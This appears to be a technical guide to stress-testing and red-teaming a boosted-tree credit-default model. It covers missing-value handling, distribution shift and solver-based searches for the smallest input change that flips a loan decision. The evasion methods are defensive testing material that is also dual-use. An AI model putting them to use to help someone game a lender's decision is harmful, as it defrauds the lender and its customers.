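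He also concludes from the loss columns that the model over-emphasises PAY_0, since setting everyone to two months late makes it badly wrong about the customers who repaid. That inference is weak because the test changed the repayment status but kept the old outcomes. Many of the customers it marked as late had actually paid on time and went on to repay, so any model that uses PAY_0 would do badly on them. A fairer check would be to compare the average prediction for customers who really were two months late with the share of them who defaulted.

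Averages can also hide opposite movements. If a change raises the predicted risk by ten points for half the customers and lowers it by ten for the rest, the partial dependence curve is flat. Individual conditional expectation (ICE) curves avoid this by making the same substitution in a single row, without averaging. Hall drew eleven, for the customers with the lowest and highest predicted risk and nine in between. They moved with the average, which he took as a sign that PAY_0 has no strong interactions with other features. Eleven of 9,054 rows are weak evidence for that, and his later search found interactions. Scoring all 9,054 rows at 26 values takes only about 235,000 predictions, and the tester can then sort customers by their largest jump in predicted risk.

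Among the eleven customers, the prediction varied most for a 24-year-old woman with a credit limit of 40,000 dollars who was two months late in September. The model gave her a 59.5% chance of default, and she did default. Setting PAY_0 to −1 lowers her prediction to 16.3%. Her August status is 0, so a tester's rule that nobody can be two months late without having been late the month before would have rejected a real customer.

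### Blank fields, impossible values and unknown categories

To test for missing data, the tester blanks one column at a time in every row and counts how many decisions change. The tester then blanks groups of columns that come from the same source. All six repayment statuses come from the billing system, so they are likely to disappear on the same day. The tester also checks what the software sends when a value is missing, because many systems write 0 or −999 where the model expects a blank.

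In the first two lines of the table, a blank PAY_0 gives the same result as −2, which has the lowest predicted risk and is another code that the published scale doesn't define. The two results also match for each of the eleven customers. When the 24-year-old's status is missing, her predicted risk falls from 59.5% to 15.1%. This is below the 30% cut-off used earlier, so she would be approved if a failed data feed left her status blank.

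Hall calls this worrisome and asks why a missing status should equal −2. It does so because of the tie described earlier, which the software breaks by convention. The results are consistent with the software sending missing values left, to the side of the lower values. A blank would then count as the smallest value in any column. In PAY_0 that makes a customer look safe. But a blank credit limit would look like the lowest limit on file, and a blank payment would look like no payment. Both raise the predicted risk, so a team that blanked only the payment amounts might conclude that the model handles missing data cautiously. Until the model is repaired, the system can decline to score a row without PAY_0.

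Out-of-range tests use values just beyond the training range, values a thousand times too large, wrong signs and wrong units. A boosted tree model returns an ordinary-looking score for all of them, so the tester should also record whether any part of the system flagged or rejected the input. A range check that refuses all negative bills would turn away real customers. The lowest September bill in the Taiwan data is −165,580 dollars, presumably for a customer in credit.

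The education codes in the data run from 0 to 6, but the published description defines only 1 to 4, so the file already contains unknown categories. Hall treats the codes as numbers and constrains the risk to rise with them, so a new code of 7 would follow the same path as 6 and count as the riskiest education. With one-hot encoding, a category without a column instead becomes a row of zeros, which describes someone with no education status. The tester should send a new code through the application form to learn whether the system stops it, maps it to "other" or scores it without a warning.

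### A grid search around one customer

Changing several features at once can expose jumps that single-feature curves miss. Hall took the 24-year-old's row and varied the four features with the most extreme effects on individual predictions: PAY_0, the July repayment status (PAY_3) and the last two payments. Ten values for each gave 10,000 combinations. Predictions ranged from 2.7% to 60.9%, and the highest was barely above her real score.

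A search cut a defaulter's predicted risk from 59.5% to 2.7%, but the changes in the three rows that the notebook prints are not feasible. In those rows, her September payment is 528,499 or 634,199 dollars, on a card with a limit of 40,000 and an August bill of 20,018. A payment of that size should leave her with a large credit balance, yet the rows still show her owing 19,012 in September.

The grid made this almost unavoidable. The code takes each column's lowest and highest values in the test data, widens the range by a tenth at either end and spaces ten points evenly across it. One customer paid several hundred thousand dollars in September, so the grid's first value above zero for that month is 105,700 dollars. In the full data, three-quarters of September payments are 5,006 dollars or less, and all of that variation falls between the first two points. Of the grid's 10,000 combinations,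 9,900 include at least one payment above 100,000 dollars.

The grid for PAY_0 is no better. Its ten values begin −2.2, −0.99, 0.22, 1.43, 2.64, and none of the ten is a code the bank uses. The most important value in the earlier table, 2, falls between 1.43 and 2.64, although 2.64 scores almost the same.

The finding might hold with a better grid. Scores stop changing above the highest threshold, so a far smaller payment could produce the same 2.7%, but these results don't show whether it would. A tester could find out by rerunning the search with the real repayment codes and with payments of 0, 1,000, 2,000, 5,000 and 20,000 dollars. Even then, a change to the repayment history would belong to the billing clerk's threat model. Hall noticed that the interaction between late status and large payments was unrealistic, because the payments exceed the credit limit. He still recommends recording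 the lowest-scoring rows and watching for them after deployment, although watching for half-million-dollar payments would catch nobody.

He ran the same search on a second customer, a defaulter to whom the model had given a predicted risk of 58.4%, to find what would reduce the error. Because this customer had defaulted, reducing the error meant raising the predicted risk, so the search largely repeated the first.

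A further search varied age, education, sex and marital status to look for groups that the model might treat unfairly. Hall found that education was unimportant and that predicted risk was higher for older, male and married customers. The search could measure the size of these three effects but could not discover their direction, because the model's constraints had already fixed it from correlations of 0.014 for age, −0.040 for sex and −0.024 for marital status. For example, the model cannot predict a lower risk for an older customer than for an otherwise identical younger one. The code also ran on a different customer from the one shown, at the 80th percentile of risk instead of the 70th, and tried ten values of sex between 0.9 and 2.2, although the data have only two.

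### Random rows

Testers use random inputs to look for faults they didn't anticipate. Hall generated a million rows by drawing each feature uniformly from its range in the test data, widened by a third at both ends. He scored the rows once unchanged and once with 15% of the values randomly set to missing. The 33% in his plot label is the amount by which he widened the ranges, not the share of missing values.

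The program has a more serious fault. For feature j with range a to b, each row should get

xⱼ = aⱼ + uⱼ(bⱼ − aⱼ)

with a fresh random uⱼ between 0 and 1 for every feature. But the code resets the random seed inside the loop over columns, so all 23 features use the same sequence of random numbers and every row has a single u. The printed output confirms it. The first row describes a customer aged 94 with a limit of 1.24 million dollars who was 9.7 months late in all six months. In the third row, all six repayment statuses are −0.214.

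Every feature rises and falls with the others, and the million rows lie along one line in 23-dimensional space. No row without missing values combines a high limit with a clean repayment record, or a low limit with a bad one. The model also gives many rows the same score. The three lowest-scoring rows all get 0.3226%.

This also spoils the comparison between the two sets. Hall reports that missing values raise the lowest and highest predictions and lower the middling ones. But if a blank counts as the smallest value in its column, blanking a field also stops the features from rising and falling together. The row with the lowest score, 0.1%, has all six repayment statuses blank. The row with the highest, 99.4%, is more than nine months late throughout, with blanks for the credit limit, the latest payment and five of the six bills. Blanks produced combinations of values that couldn't occur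 in the rest of the test, so the effect of the blanks themselves cannot be separated from the effect of more varied combinations.

Moving one line of code out of the loop would fix the seed. A better design would also shuffle the real values within each column instead of drawing them uniformly, then discard rows that break the constraints. Shuffling rules out ages of 94 and fractional values for sex. The remaining rows are good for finding crashes, blank scores and broken monotonic constraints. They are little help in estimating how often real customers meet a fault, because shuffled rows still don't occur with realistic frequency.

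### Segments where the model does badly

A model that performs well on average can still fail for a particular group, such as young customers with high limits. In a companion notebook, *Residual analysis for model debugging*, Hall (2019) looks for such patterns in the errors of an XGBoost model of the same customers. A tester can check one column at a time by eye but needs a search program to check combinations of columns.

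SliceLine is one of the best known. *Detecting Systematic Weaknesses in Vision Models along Predefined Human-Understandable Dimensions* (2025), which applies it to descriptions of images, sets out the procedure:

1. Give every row an error, for instance 1 if the model classified it wrongly and 0 otherwise.
2. Form every segment with one condition, such as "education = 2", and drop those below a minimum size.
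3. Score the segments and keep a list of the worst.
4. Combine conditions in pairs, then in threes, up to a chosen depth, and update the list at each level.

The program must first cut numeric columns into ranges. Adding a condition never makes a segment larger, so once "aged over 70" is too small, the program can skip every combination that contains it. This keeps the search manageable. *AutoSlicer* (2022) notes that SliceLine treats the search as a linear algebra problem, which matrix software solves efficiently.

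The score weighs the size of a segment against its error:

score = α(e_S / e − 1) − (1 − α)(n / n_S − 1)

Here e is the average error over all n rows, e_S is the average over the n_S rows of the segment, and α sets how much the error counts. The whole dataset scores zero. Suppose the model is wrong for 18% of 9,000 customers and α is 0.95. A segment of 900 customers with 36% errors scores 0.95 × 1 − 0.05 × 9 = 0.50. A segment of 300 with the same error rate scores −0.50, so the search doesn't report it. If a lender cares about a small group, the tester should examine that group directly rather than rely on the search to find it.

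Searching many segments for weak ones can raise false alarms. Splitting each of the 23 Taiwan features into five groups gives 25 combinations for each of the 253 pairs of features, or 6,325 segments. Even if the model's true error rate were 18% in every segment, a test at the usual 5% level would flag about 316 of them. *Automated Data Slicing for Model Validation* (2018), which describes an earlier program called Slice Finder, warns of this problem.

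One remedy is to divide the 5% significance level by the number of comparisons. A segment of 100 customers then needs an error rate of about 35% to count as weak, compared with 24% if it were the only segment tested. That is strict enough to miss real weaknesses. If the data allow it, it is better to search for weak segments in one half of the held-back rows and test only the ten worst on the other half. With ten comparisons, a segment of 100 customers needs an error rate of only about 28%.

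A segment with high error may not reveal a fault in the model. If half the customers in a group default regardless of what their records contain, no model can classify more than about half of them correctly. Ranking segments by error therefore finds customers whose outcomes are hard to predict as well as those the model handles badly. To separate the two, the tester can compare the average predicted risk with the observed default rate in the segment, or train a second model and see whether it does better there.

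### Simulating a recession

Hall advises testers to imagine a recession and generate data for it. The quickest version of this test uses only the partial dependence table. If a fifth of customers slipped from a status of 0 to two months late, the average predicted risk would rise by roughly 0.2 × (55.7 − 17.6), or 7.6 percentage points. A lender would also want to know how many customers cross the cut-off, which requires altering actual rows. The changes should be consistent with each other, with later payments, smaller amounts paid and larger bills for the same people.

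That simulates only one effect of a recession, which is that more customers fall behind on payments. The model can respond to this because lateness is one of its inputs. But a customer who pays on time may also become more likely to default next month because her employer is about to close, even though nothing in her row has changed.

In an invented portfolio, 10% of customers are late and 70% of them default, compared with 17% of the rest, so the overall default rate is 22.3%. If the late share doubles to 20% and both default rates stay the same, the overall rate rises to 27.6%, and an accurate model predicts this. If the late share stays at 10% but the two default rates rise to 80% and 25%, the overall rate reaches 30.5%, while the model still predicts 22.3%. Statisticians call the first change an X-shift and the second a Y|X-shift, meaning a change in the outcome given the inputs. Altering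 the inputs cannot show how a model will perform under a Y|X-shift. To test that, the tester has to assume new default rates or find data from somewhere conditions actually changed.

### Other regions, other groups

The usual test is to hold out a whole region or customer group, train on the others and compare the accuracy on held-back rows from inside and outside the training groups. Gardner, Popović and Schmidt (2023), in *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift*, did this for 15 yes-or-no prediction tasks and 19 methods. For each task they report the accuracy lost by the better of a tuned XGBoost and a tuned LightGBM model, of which these are examples:

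| Prediction | What differed in the new data | Accuracy lost (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Student's next answer is correct | School | 34.5 |
| Repayment of a home equity credit line | Outside estimate of the customer's risk | 22.6 |
| Public health insurance coverage | Disability status | 14.5 |
| Hospital readmission of diabetic patients | Source of admission | 5.9 |
| Income above $56,000 | Region | 1.3 |

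The median loss over the 15 tasks was 5.1 points. The same loss should not be expected of a new model, because Gardner and colleagues kept only tasks where well-tuned models showed a significant gap. The results show how large the loss can be, and the credit task had one of the largest.

None of the 19 methods tested consistently beat boosted trees on the new data, so switching methods wouldn't have helped much. The methods designed for robustness narrowed the gap in performance between familiar and new data mostly by doing worse on the familiar data. The gap tended to be larger when the share of positive cases changed more, with a correlation of about 0.7. A lender that moves into a riskier population should therefore first check whether its predicted default rates still match the observed ones.

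Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, compared places and years in five tabular datasets from US census and traffic records, and found 169 pairs in which accuracy fell by more than 8 points. In 87% of these pairs (80% according to an earlier passage of the paper), over half of the loss came from a Y|X-shift, a change in the relationship between the features and the outcome. They suspect that missing columns cause these shifts, since tables rarely record everything that determines an outcome.

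The paper's main example supports this. An XGBoost model trained in California to predict income was 81.7% accurate there and 71.4% accurate in Puerto Rico. Adding a column for how well a person speaks English (ENG in the census data) changed these figures to 81.8% and 79.7%, which closed about four-fifths of the gap.

Liu and colleagues also describe a method for finding where the relationship has changed, and it works with XGBoost throughout. The tester trains a classifier to tell old rows from new ones and uses its output to give most weight to the kinds of customer that occur in both. The tester then fits one prediction model to the old outcomes and another to the new, and trains a shallow decision tree to find where their predictions differ most. For the income model, the tree identified college-educated women over 30 in professional jobs with ordinary full-time hours. The method needs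 outcomes from the new place, which a lender gets only after some customers there have had time to default.

The two papers differ on whether a model's accuracy in the setting it was trained in predicts its accuracy elsewhere. Gardner and colleagues found a correlation of 0.81 between the two accuracies. Liu and colleagues found much weaker relationships, with accuracy in California explaining only 19% of the variation in accuracy in Puerto Rico across thousands of model settings. The results differ partly because Gardner and colleagues pooled 15 tasks, and an easy task tends to be easy everywhere. Liu and colleagues compared models on the same task, as somebody choosing a model has to do, so their weaker result is the relevant one for that choice.

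### Later periods

For most lenders, the change that matters is the passage of time. *TabReD* (Rubachev, Kartashev and colleagues, 2024) collected eight industrial datasets with dates, including loan applications from the lender Home Credit, and tested every model on rows later than its training data. Boosted trees performed well. On the Home Credit loans, XGBoost reached an AUC of 0.867, LightGBM 0.866 and CatBoost 0.862, while the best neural model, which averaged several networks, reached 0.859. Across all eight datasets, that neural model ranked slightly ahead of XGBoost.

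Rubachev and colleagues ran a second comparison that a red team can copy. For a subset of models, they made three splits by date and three random splits of the same sizes, and compared the scores. XGBoost's lead over simple neural networks shrank on the later periods in six of the eight datasets. A random split therefore makes boosted trees look better than they would in deployment. The researchers suggest that boosted trees may be less robust to change, or may benefit in random splits from clues about the date that wouldn't be available in deployment.

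Repeating the training with new random seeds is no substitute for testing on later data, because a model whose results barely vary between seeds can go out of date just as fast as one whose results vary widely. *Understanding the Limits of Deep Tabular Methods with Temporal Shift* (2025) reports standard deviations for models on the same eight datasets. On the Home Credit loans, XGBoost's AUC had a standard deviation of only 0.0005, compared with 0.0166 for a neural network called SNN.

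The Taiwan data don't allow a test on later periods because they cover one six-month history and a single outcome. Hall's random split was the only kind available that gave comparable training and test sets. A tester can still hold out a group, for example by training on customers with limits above 100,000 dollars and testing on the rest. A lender with its own records can test later periods by training on everything up to a given month, skipping the months in which outcomes were still unknown, and measuring performance on each later month separately. A steady decline in performance suggests how often to retrain, while a sudden drop gives the tester a date to investigate.

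## Finding the smallest change that flips a decision when the model file is available

In a stress test, a tester changes a row and then checks the score. With the model file, the tester can instead compute the smallest change that turns a particular refusal into an approval. Few outside attackers have the file, but the red team usually does. No attacker under the same constraints, with or without the file, can flip that row with a smaller change.

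Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph (2016), in *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers*, set this up as an optimisation problem. For a row x, a classifier c and a distance d, the task is to

minimise d(x, x′) over all rows x′, subject to c(x′) ≠ c(x)

The optimal evasion problem is to find the smallest change to an input that flips the model's decision. The size of the change can be measured by L0, L1, L2 or L∞ distance or, with small changes to the formulation, by a price in dollars.

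### Why the search is finite but hard

The score is constant within each region between split thresholds, so the tester only needs to consider the point in each region that is closest to x. For each feature, that point keeps x's value if it falls within the region's range, and otherwise takes the nearest edge of that range. Scoring these points and choosing the closest one that flips the decision would solve the problem exactly.

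The search is hard because there are so many regions. If each of the 23 Taiwan features had 20 thresholds, dividing it into 21 intervals, there would be 21²³ regions, or about 2.6 × 10³⁰.

A strict threat model can leave few enough combinations to check them all. Suppose the refused customer in the earlier example may change only her education, her marital status and her September bill. With four education codes, three marital codes and at most 256 intervals for the bill, she has at most 3,072 combinations, which an ordinary computer can score almost instantly. If none of them flips the decision, the tester has proved that no allowed change flips it, without special software. But a billing clerk who can rewrite six repayment statuses and six payments has around 10²⁰ combinations, so the tester needs a better method.

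No method is fast on every model unless the P ≠ NP conjecture is false. Kantchelian and colleagues show that even finding any row with a positive margin, at whatever distance, is NP-complete, which means that a proposed answer can be checked quickly but nobody knows a method that finds answers quickly in every case. Their proof turns 3-SAT, a standard hard problem, into a tree model. A 3-SAT problem is a list of clauses such as "a or not b or c", and the task is to decide whether some choice of true and false values satisfies all of them.

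For a list of 13 clauses, the construction uses 13 trees. Each tree tests the three variables in its clause, and only one path through the tree makes the clause false. That path's leaf has the value −13, and every other leaf has the value 1. A row that satisfies all the clauses therefore has a margin of 13, while a row that fails at least one has a margin of at most 12 − 13 = −1. Anyone who could always find a row with a positive margin quickly could therefore solve 3-SAT quickly.

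This result describes the worst case, and a model trained on credit data may be much easier to search. In practice, the time a good solver takes on the model being tested matters more.

### The problem as a mixed-integer program

Kantchelian and colleagues translate the search into a mixed-integer linear program, which minimises a linear expression subject to linear constraints, with some variables restricted to whole numbers. General-purpose solvers such as Gurobi handle these programs well, so the tester only has to express the model in this form.

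Their example is a single tree with two features and four leaves. The root tests whether x₀ < 2. If so, a second test, x₀ < 1, leads to a leaf with value −2 (yes) or 1 (no). If not, the second test is x₁ < 1, which leads to −1 (yes) or 2 (no). The sign of the margin determines the decision. The row to attack is x = (0, 3), which reaches the first leaf and has a margin of −2.

**Split conditions.** Each distinct condition gets a variable that is 1 if the altered row satisfies it and 0 otherwise. Here p₀ stands for x₀ < 2, p₁ for x₀ < 1 and p₂ for x₁ < 1. A number below 1 is also below 2, so the program needs the constraint

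p₁ ≤ p₀

A feature with more thresholds needs a longer chain of the same kind.

**Leaves.** Each leaf gets a variable between 0 and 1, and exactly one leaf per tree must be active:

l₁ + l₂ + l₃ + l₄ = 1

Further constraints tie the leaves to the conditions, first at the root and then at the two lower splits:

l₁ + l₂ = p₀ = 1 − (l₃ + l₄)

l₁ ≤ p₁ ≤ 1 − l₂

l₃ ≤ p₂ ≤ 1 − l₄

If p₀ is 1, for example, the first line sets l₃ and l₄ to 0. Once every p is 0 or 1, these constraints force every l to be 0 or 1, so the solver has to branch only on the split conditions.

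**The flipped decision.** The margin is the sum of the leaf values, each multiplied by its variable. The original margin is negative, so the new one must not be:

−2l₁ + l₂ − l₃ + 2l₄ ≥ 0

With many trees, the sum covers all their leaves. For the lender with a 30% cut-off, the starting score plus this sum would instead have to be at most −0.85.

**The objective.** The distance is also a weighted sum of the split variables. From x₀ = 0, the squared distance is 0 if the new value stays below 1, 1² = 1 if it moves into the interval from 1 to 2, and 2² = 4 if it goes to 2 or beyond. The expression 4 − 3p₀ − p₁ takes exactly these values. From x₁ = 3, getting below 1 costs 2² = 4, so the squared L2 distance is

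4 − 3p₀ − p₁ + 4p₂

For L0, which counts changed features, the objective is 1 − p₁ + p₂. For L∞, the program adds a variable b, requires each feature's change to be at most b, and minimises b.

The example is small enough to list every region:

| New x₀ | New x₁ | Margin | L0 | Squared L2 | Flips? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| below 1 | 1 or more | −2 | 0 | 0 | No |
| below 1 | below 1 | −2 | 1 | 4 | No |
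| 1 to 2 | 1 or more | 1 | 1 | 1 | Yes |
| 1 to 2 | below 1 | 1 | 2 | 5 | Yes |
| 2 or more | 1 or more | 2 | 1 | 4 | Yes |
| 2 or more | below 1 | −1 | 2 | 8 | No |

The smallest change under L2 takes the row to (1, 3), with a squared distance of 1. Under L0 there is a tie, since raising x₀ to 1 and raising it to 2 both change one feature. (The figure caption in the paper gives the third leaf as 1 where the constraint uses −1. The smallest change is the same either way.)

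A solver finds the smallest change without listing the regions. It first lets the p variables take fractional values, which makes the program easy to solve. In the example, this relaxed version has its minimum at p₀ = 1, p₁ = ⅓ and p₂ = 0, where the squared distance is ⅔. No real row has p₁ = ⅓, but ⅔ is a lower bound on the squared distance of any real solution. The solver then tries both values of p₁. With p₁ = 1, the row stays in the leaf worth −2 and can't flip. With p₁ = 0, the smallest squared distance is 1 and all the p variables are whole numbers, so the search ends. This branching can take hours on a large model, but a solver that stops early still reports its best solution so far and a lower bound on the squared distance in the cases it hasn't searched.

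### Adding feasibility and prices

Rules about feasible changes enter the program as extra constraints. Suppose x₀ can be 1 or more only when x₁ is below 1. In terms of the split variables, p₁ and p₂ cannot both be 0:

p₁ + p₂ ≥ 1

This rules out the previous answer. The decision still flips only where x₀ is between 1 and 2 and x₁ is below 1, so the attacker must change both features, and the squared distance rises from 1 to just over 5. If x₀ were fixed instead, the tester would set p₀ = p₁ = 1. The program would then have no solution, which proves that no permitted change flips the decision.

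Kantchelian and colleagues give a constraint for a group of K one-hot columns. If each variable p means "this column is below 0.5", the p variables must add up to K − 1, so that exactly one column contains a 1. This prevents a customer from being marked as both married and single, for example. A ratio of two features is harder to express because it isn't linear, but when a customer's credit limit is fixed, a condition on the ratio of bill to limit becomes a condition on the bill alone. With a limit of 50,000 dollars, a ratio below 0.6 is the same condition as a bill below 30,000 dollars, so the two can share a variable.

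The objective can also be any cost that adds up over the features, such as the darknet prices that Kireev and colleagues used, because each interval of each feature has its own weight. Blank fields are harder to handle, because the default directions they follow may not match any number the feature could take. The tester can add a variable for each field that may be blank, or run the program again with the field blanked.

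### What the digit experiment shows about tables

Kantchelian and colleagues tested the method on models that had to tell a handwritten 2 from a 6. They used 11,876 images for training and 1,990 for testing, each with 784 pixels. They compared eight models, including a version of the boosted trees that they had hardened against evasion. They looked for the smallest change that would cause a mistake on each of 100 test images that the models had classified correctly.

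The ordinary XGBoost model, which had 1,000 trees, misclassified five test images (0.25%). It and a random forest were among the easiest models to evade on all four distances, and tiny L1 or L2 changes were enough to fool them. Two logistic regressions made six times as many test errors as the XGBoost model but were harder to evade.

The solver found the true minimum change for the ordinary tree models and the linear models, so the comparison between them is exact. For the neural network and a support vector machine, the researchers had to use approximate searches, which may have missed smaller changes and so made these models look more robust than they were. The hardened boosted trees may also look more robust than they were, because the solver hadn't finished after a day and the researchers reported the best evasion it found in an hour.

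Distance means more for pixels than for the columns of a loan application, and pixels can change independently of one another. An attacker also has far more places to make a small change among 784 pixels than among 23 columns, most of which are in the bank's own records. The experiment does show that a sum of trees can have an excellent test score while many rows are a small change away from a different decision, and this doesn't depend on the data being images. But it doesn't show how much an applicant would have to change, or whether trees would still rank last if the search obeyed feasibility constraints and accounted for the cost of each change.

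### Faster searches

When the solver is too slow, a tester can give up the guarantee of the smallest change. The simplest alternative in the same paper is a greedy search for L0. At each step, it makes the single feature change that moves the margin furthest in the desired direction, stopping when the decision flips.

Finding the best single change by trying every candidate value is slow. A model with 1,000 trees of depth 4 can have 15,000 splits, so there are up to 15,000 values to try, and scoring each one means going through all 1,000 trees, for a total of about 60 million comparisons per step. Kantchelian and colleagues avoid this with a method they call symbolic prediction. It goes through each tree once, following every branch that x could reach by changing at most one feature. At each leaf, it records the feature, the interval of values that leads there and the leaf's value. Adding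 up these records across the trees shows which feature and interval change the total most. The number of operations grows roughly as the number of splits times its logarithm, which is around 200,000 in this case.

The greedy search can miss the smallest change. In the four-leaf example, it raises x₀ to 2 because the leaf there has a value of 2 instead of 1, but raising x₀ to 1 would have been enough to flip the decision. The search does worse under the rule p₁ + p₂ ≥ 1. Changing both features would flip the decision, but every allowed change to a single feature leaves the margin at −2, so the search has no basis for choosing one.

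Leaf-to-leaf search, which Zhang, Zhang and Hsieh introduced in 2020, starts from a row that already has the wrong decision and notes which leaf the row reaches in each tree. It then looks at neighbouring combinations of leaves, moves to one that is closer to x and still has the wrong decision, and repeats until there is none. In the four-leaf example, it could start at (2, 3) and would move to (1, 3). In a larger model, it can stop before it finds the closest row with the wrong decision, so testers usually run it from several starting points.

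*Versatile Verification of Tree Ensembles* (Devos, Meert and Davis, 2021) presents Veritas, which also works with leaves. It was built to check several properties of tree models, including whether two people who differ only in a protected attribute get different predictions. Veritas picks one leaf from each tree, adding a leaf only if some row could reach it and all the leaves already chosen. A heuristic directs the search towards the combinations that look most promising. The tester usually sets a maximum distance and searches for the highest or lowest score within it, so the result is a confident error but not necessarily the closest one.

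Cascioli, Devos and colleagues (2024), in *Faster Repeated Evasion Attacks in Tree Ensembles*, timed both approaches on ten datasets. For 10,000 rows and an XGBoost model, the mixed-integer program took between 7.7 minutes and 3.7 hours, depending on the dataset, and Veritas took between 6.4 seconds and 12 minutes. Veritas was faster partly because its task was easier, since it only searched within a fixed L∞ distance while the mixed-integer program minimised that distance. Even on the slowest dataset, the mixed-integer program averaged 1.3 seconds per row. At that rate, a red team could test a thousand customers in about 22 minutes.

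Other models can take far longer to search. In *Verifiable Boosted Tree Ensembles*, Calzavara, Lucchese and colleagues (2024) allowed the same kind of program 10 seconds per row on a dataset of spam web pages, using L0, and it ran out of time on over 90% of the rows. Cascioli and colleagues averaged about 0.14 seconds per row on the same data, but with L∞ and a different model. A tester should therefore time a few dozen rows with the actual model and distance before promising a schedule.

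Cascioli and colleagues' own contribution is to reuse earlier attacks. They noticed that successful attacks on the same model keep changing the same few features. On two datasets they examined closely, fewer than 10% of the features were changed in more than 5% of the attacks. Their method first attacks a few hundred rows, counts which features change, and then holds all the others fixed. Fixing those values makes whole branches of the trees unreachable, so the program removes them before searching.

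Any attack this reduced search finds also works on the full model, but the search may find nothing even when an attack using other features exists. This happened for 6.4% of rows on average and 11.8% at worst. A mixed version runs the full search whenever the reduced one fails, so it finds an attack whenever the full search would.

| Speed-up on XGBoost models | Reduced search only | With the full search as a fallback |
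|---|---|---|
| Mixed-integer program | 2.4 to 6.6 times | 1.6 to 5.5 times |
| Veritas | 1.6 to 19.9 times | 1.4 to 3.8 times |

The paper's headline figure of 35 times comes from a random forest. It recommends the method only for data with many features, and the smallest dataset it tested had 33, so a model of the Taiwan customers would probably gain little. Pruning is still useful there, because features that the threat model fixes make branches unreachable in the same way.

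### Proving that no small change works

A robustness certificate proves that no change within a stated limit alters the decision on a given row. The mixed-integer program produces one whenever it finishes. In the four-leaf example without extra rules, the smallest L2 change that flips the decision is 1, so no smaller change can flip it. The certificate covers only one row and one limit, and it doesn't show that the original decision was right.

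A much quicker method takes each tree separately, finds the leaves that the row could reach within the limit, and picks the one most favourable to the attacker. It then adds up the values of the chosen leaves. If the total doesn't cross the cut-off, no attack exists within the limit. If it does, the result is unclear, because there may be no single row that reaches all the chosen leaves.

Suppose two trees split on the September bill. The first adds −0.4 below 20,000 dollars and 0.1 above. The second adds 0.3 below 20,500 and −0.2 above. A customer owes 20,200 and can move the bill by up to 500 either way. The quick method adds the lowest reachable leaf from each tree, −0.4 and −0.2, and gets −0.6. But no bill is both below 20,000 and above 20,500, so the lowest total the customer can reach is −0.1. If approval requires −0.3 or lower, the quick method wrongly indicates that the customer may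 be able to flip the decision.

Calzavara and colleagues remove the false alarms by training a large-spread ensemble, in which two trees may use thresholds on the same feature only if the thresholds are more than twice the attacker's limit apart. If the second tree split at 21,500 instead, a 500-dollar change could cross the first threshold or the second but never both. The most favourable leaves are then always compatible, so the quick method gives the exact answer for L∞, in time proportional to the size of the model. For the other distances, a single limit covers the changes for all the trees combined, so the attacker has to choose which trees to change. That problem remains NP-hard, but the researchers give an algorithm that is fast in practice.

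They trained such models by making LightGBM skip any threshold too close to one in an earlier tree, and tested them on two image datasets and the spam data. Under L∞ limits, the models were as accurate as ordinary boosted trees. On the spam data, with the largest limit, so many of an established tool's checks ran out of time that it could only narrow the share of rows on which the ordinary model was robust to between 61% and 97%. The large-spread model was robust on exactly 96%. With models of equal size, the established tool took 2,142 seconds to check 500 rows on the ordinary model, while their own tool took 4 seconds on the large-spread one.

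These datasets had between 254 and 784 features, so each new tree could use features that earlier trees had not used. A credit table leaves much less room for this. If the attacker can change payment delay by at most one month, two trees can both split on PAY_0 only if their thresholds are more than two months apart. Since PAY_0 is the most informative column in the Taiwan data, the loss of accuracy could be serious. The restriction is stricter for L0, because an L0 attacker can change a feature by any amount. No two trees may share a feature, so a model with 23 features could have at most 23 trees. Even on the spam data, the L0 version lowered accuracy from 99% to 96%. A lender would have to measure this loss on its own records before adopting the method.

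### Checking a feature for every possible customer

Certificates for individual rows don't show whether the model mistreats a customer nobody has tested. *Sensitivity Verification for Additive Decision Tree Ensembles* (Ahmad, Tayal and colleagues, 2025) examines whether any two possible rows that differ only in chosen features get opposite decisions. Both decisions must be confident, to exclude borderline cases. In the paper's experiments, one row had to score at least 65% and the other at most 35%.

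This problem is NP-hard even for a single feature. Varshney, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Aware and Scalable Sensitivity Analysis for Decision Tree Ensembles*, proved that it remains NP-hard when each tree has only one split. Their proof uses subset sum, the problem of deciding whether some of the whole numbers in a list add up to a target. For example, the numbers might be 3, 5 and 8 and the target 11. Three trees each add their number or zero to the margin, and a fourth adds −11.5 or −10.5, depending on the feature under test. Changing that feature can flip the sign of the margin only if the other three trees add up to exactly 11, as 3 and 8 do.

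Ahmad and colleagues' tool, SensPB, handled many ordinary models quickly, averaging 8.3 seconds per feature on a model with 80 trees. With 100 deeper trees trained on physics data, it averaged about 20 minutes per feature, and some features exceeded the one-hour limit. The tool rounds leaf values in the direction that admits more pairs, so a report that no pair exists is reliable. However, with the paper's settings, each row of a reported pair may miss the required margin by about 0.1, so the tester should score the pair again with the real model.

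A genuine pair can still be irrelevant if its rows are implausible. For example, a solver that may choose any values could return two customers aged 94 with impossible bills. Varshney and colleagues therefore direct the search towards plausible rows. One of their methods favours values that are common in each column, but it treats the columns as independent, so it can still combine common values that never occur together. Another method excludes regions that contain little data. They report that their tool, SViM, works on models with up to 800 trees of depth 8.

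A single pair doesn't show how widespread a problem is, so *Quantifying Sensitivity for Tree Ensembles* (Naik, Garg and colleagues, 2026) estimates how many regions of the input space have such a partner. Most of its tests counted a region if crossing a single threshold of the chosen feature moved the margin by more than 2. An increase of 2 in the margin would raise a customer's predicted risk from 22%, the Taiwan default rate, to 68%. The paper's tool, XCount, finished 1,552 of 3,194 test problems within 30 minutes each, more than twice as many as the next best tool. It finished fewer than half of the problems with over 400 split conditions.

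The count gives an empty region the same weight as one with a thousand customers. The share of real customers whose decision flips when only that feature changes is simpler and usually more informative for a lender. Computing it takes at most a few hundred predictions per customer. The solvers are worth the extra effort when the lender needs to rule out a failure for everyone, including future customers.

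### What to record for each row

A single attack success rate hides the difference between rows the tester proved safe and rows where the search gave up. The record for each row should therefore include the smallest change found, the lower bound, whether the solver ran out of time, and which features moved. These invented results assume the $2,000 budget from the earlier example:

| Customer | Cheapest change found | Lower bound | Solver | Features moved | Result |
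|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $310 | $310 | Finished | Bill | Attack succeeds |
| B | $1,900 | $850 | Ran out of time | Bill, education | Attack succeeds |
| C | None | $2,600 | Ran out of time | None | Safe within budget |
| D | None | $700 | Ran out of time | None | Unknown |

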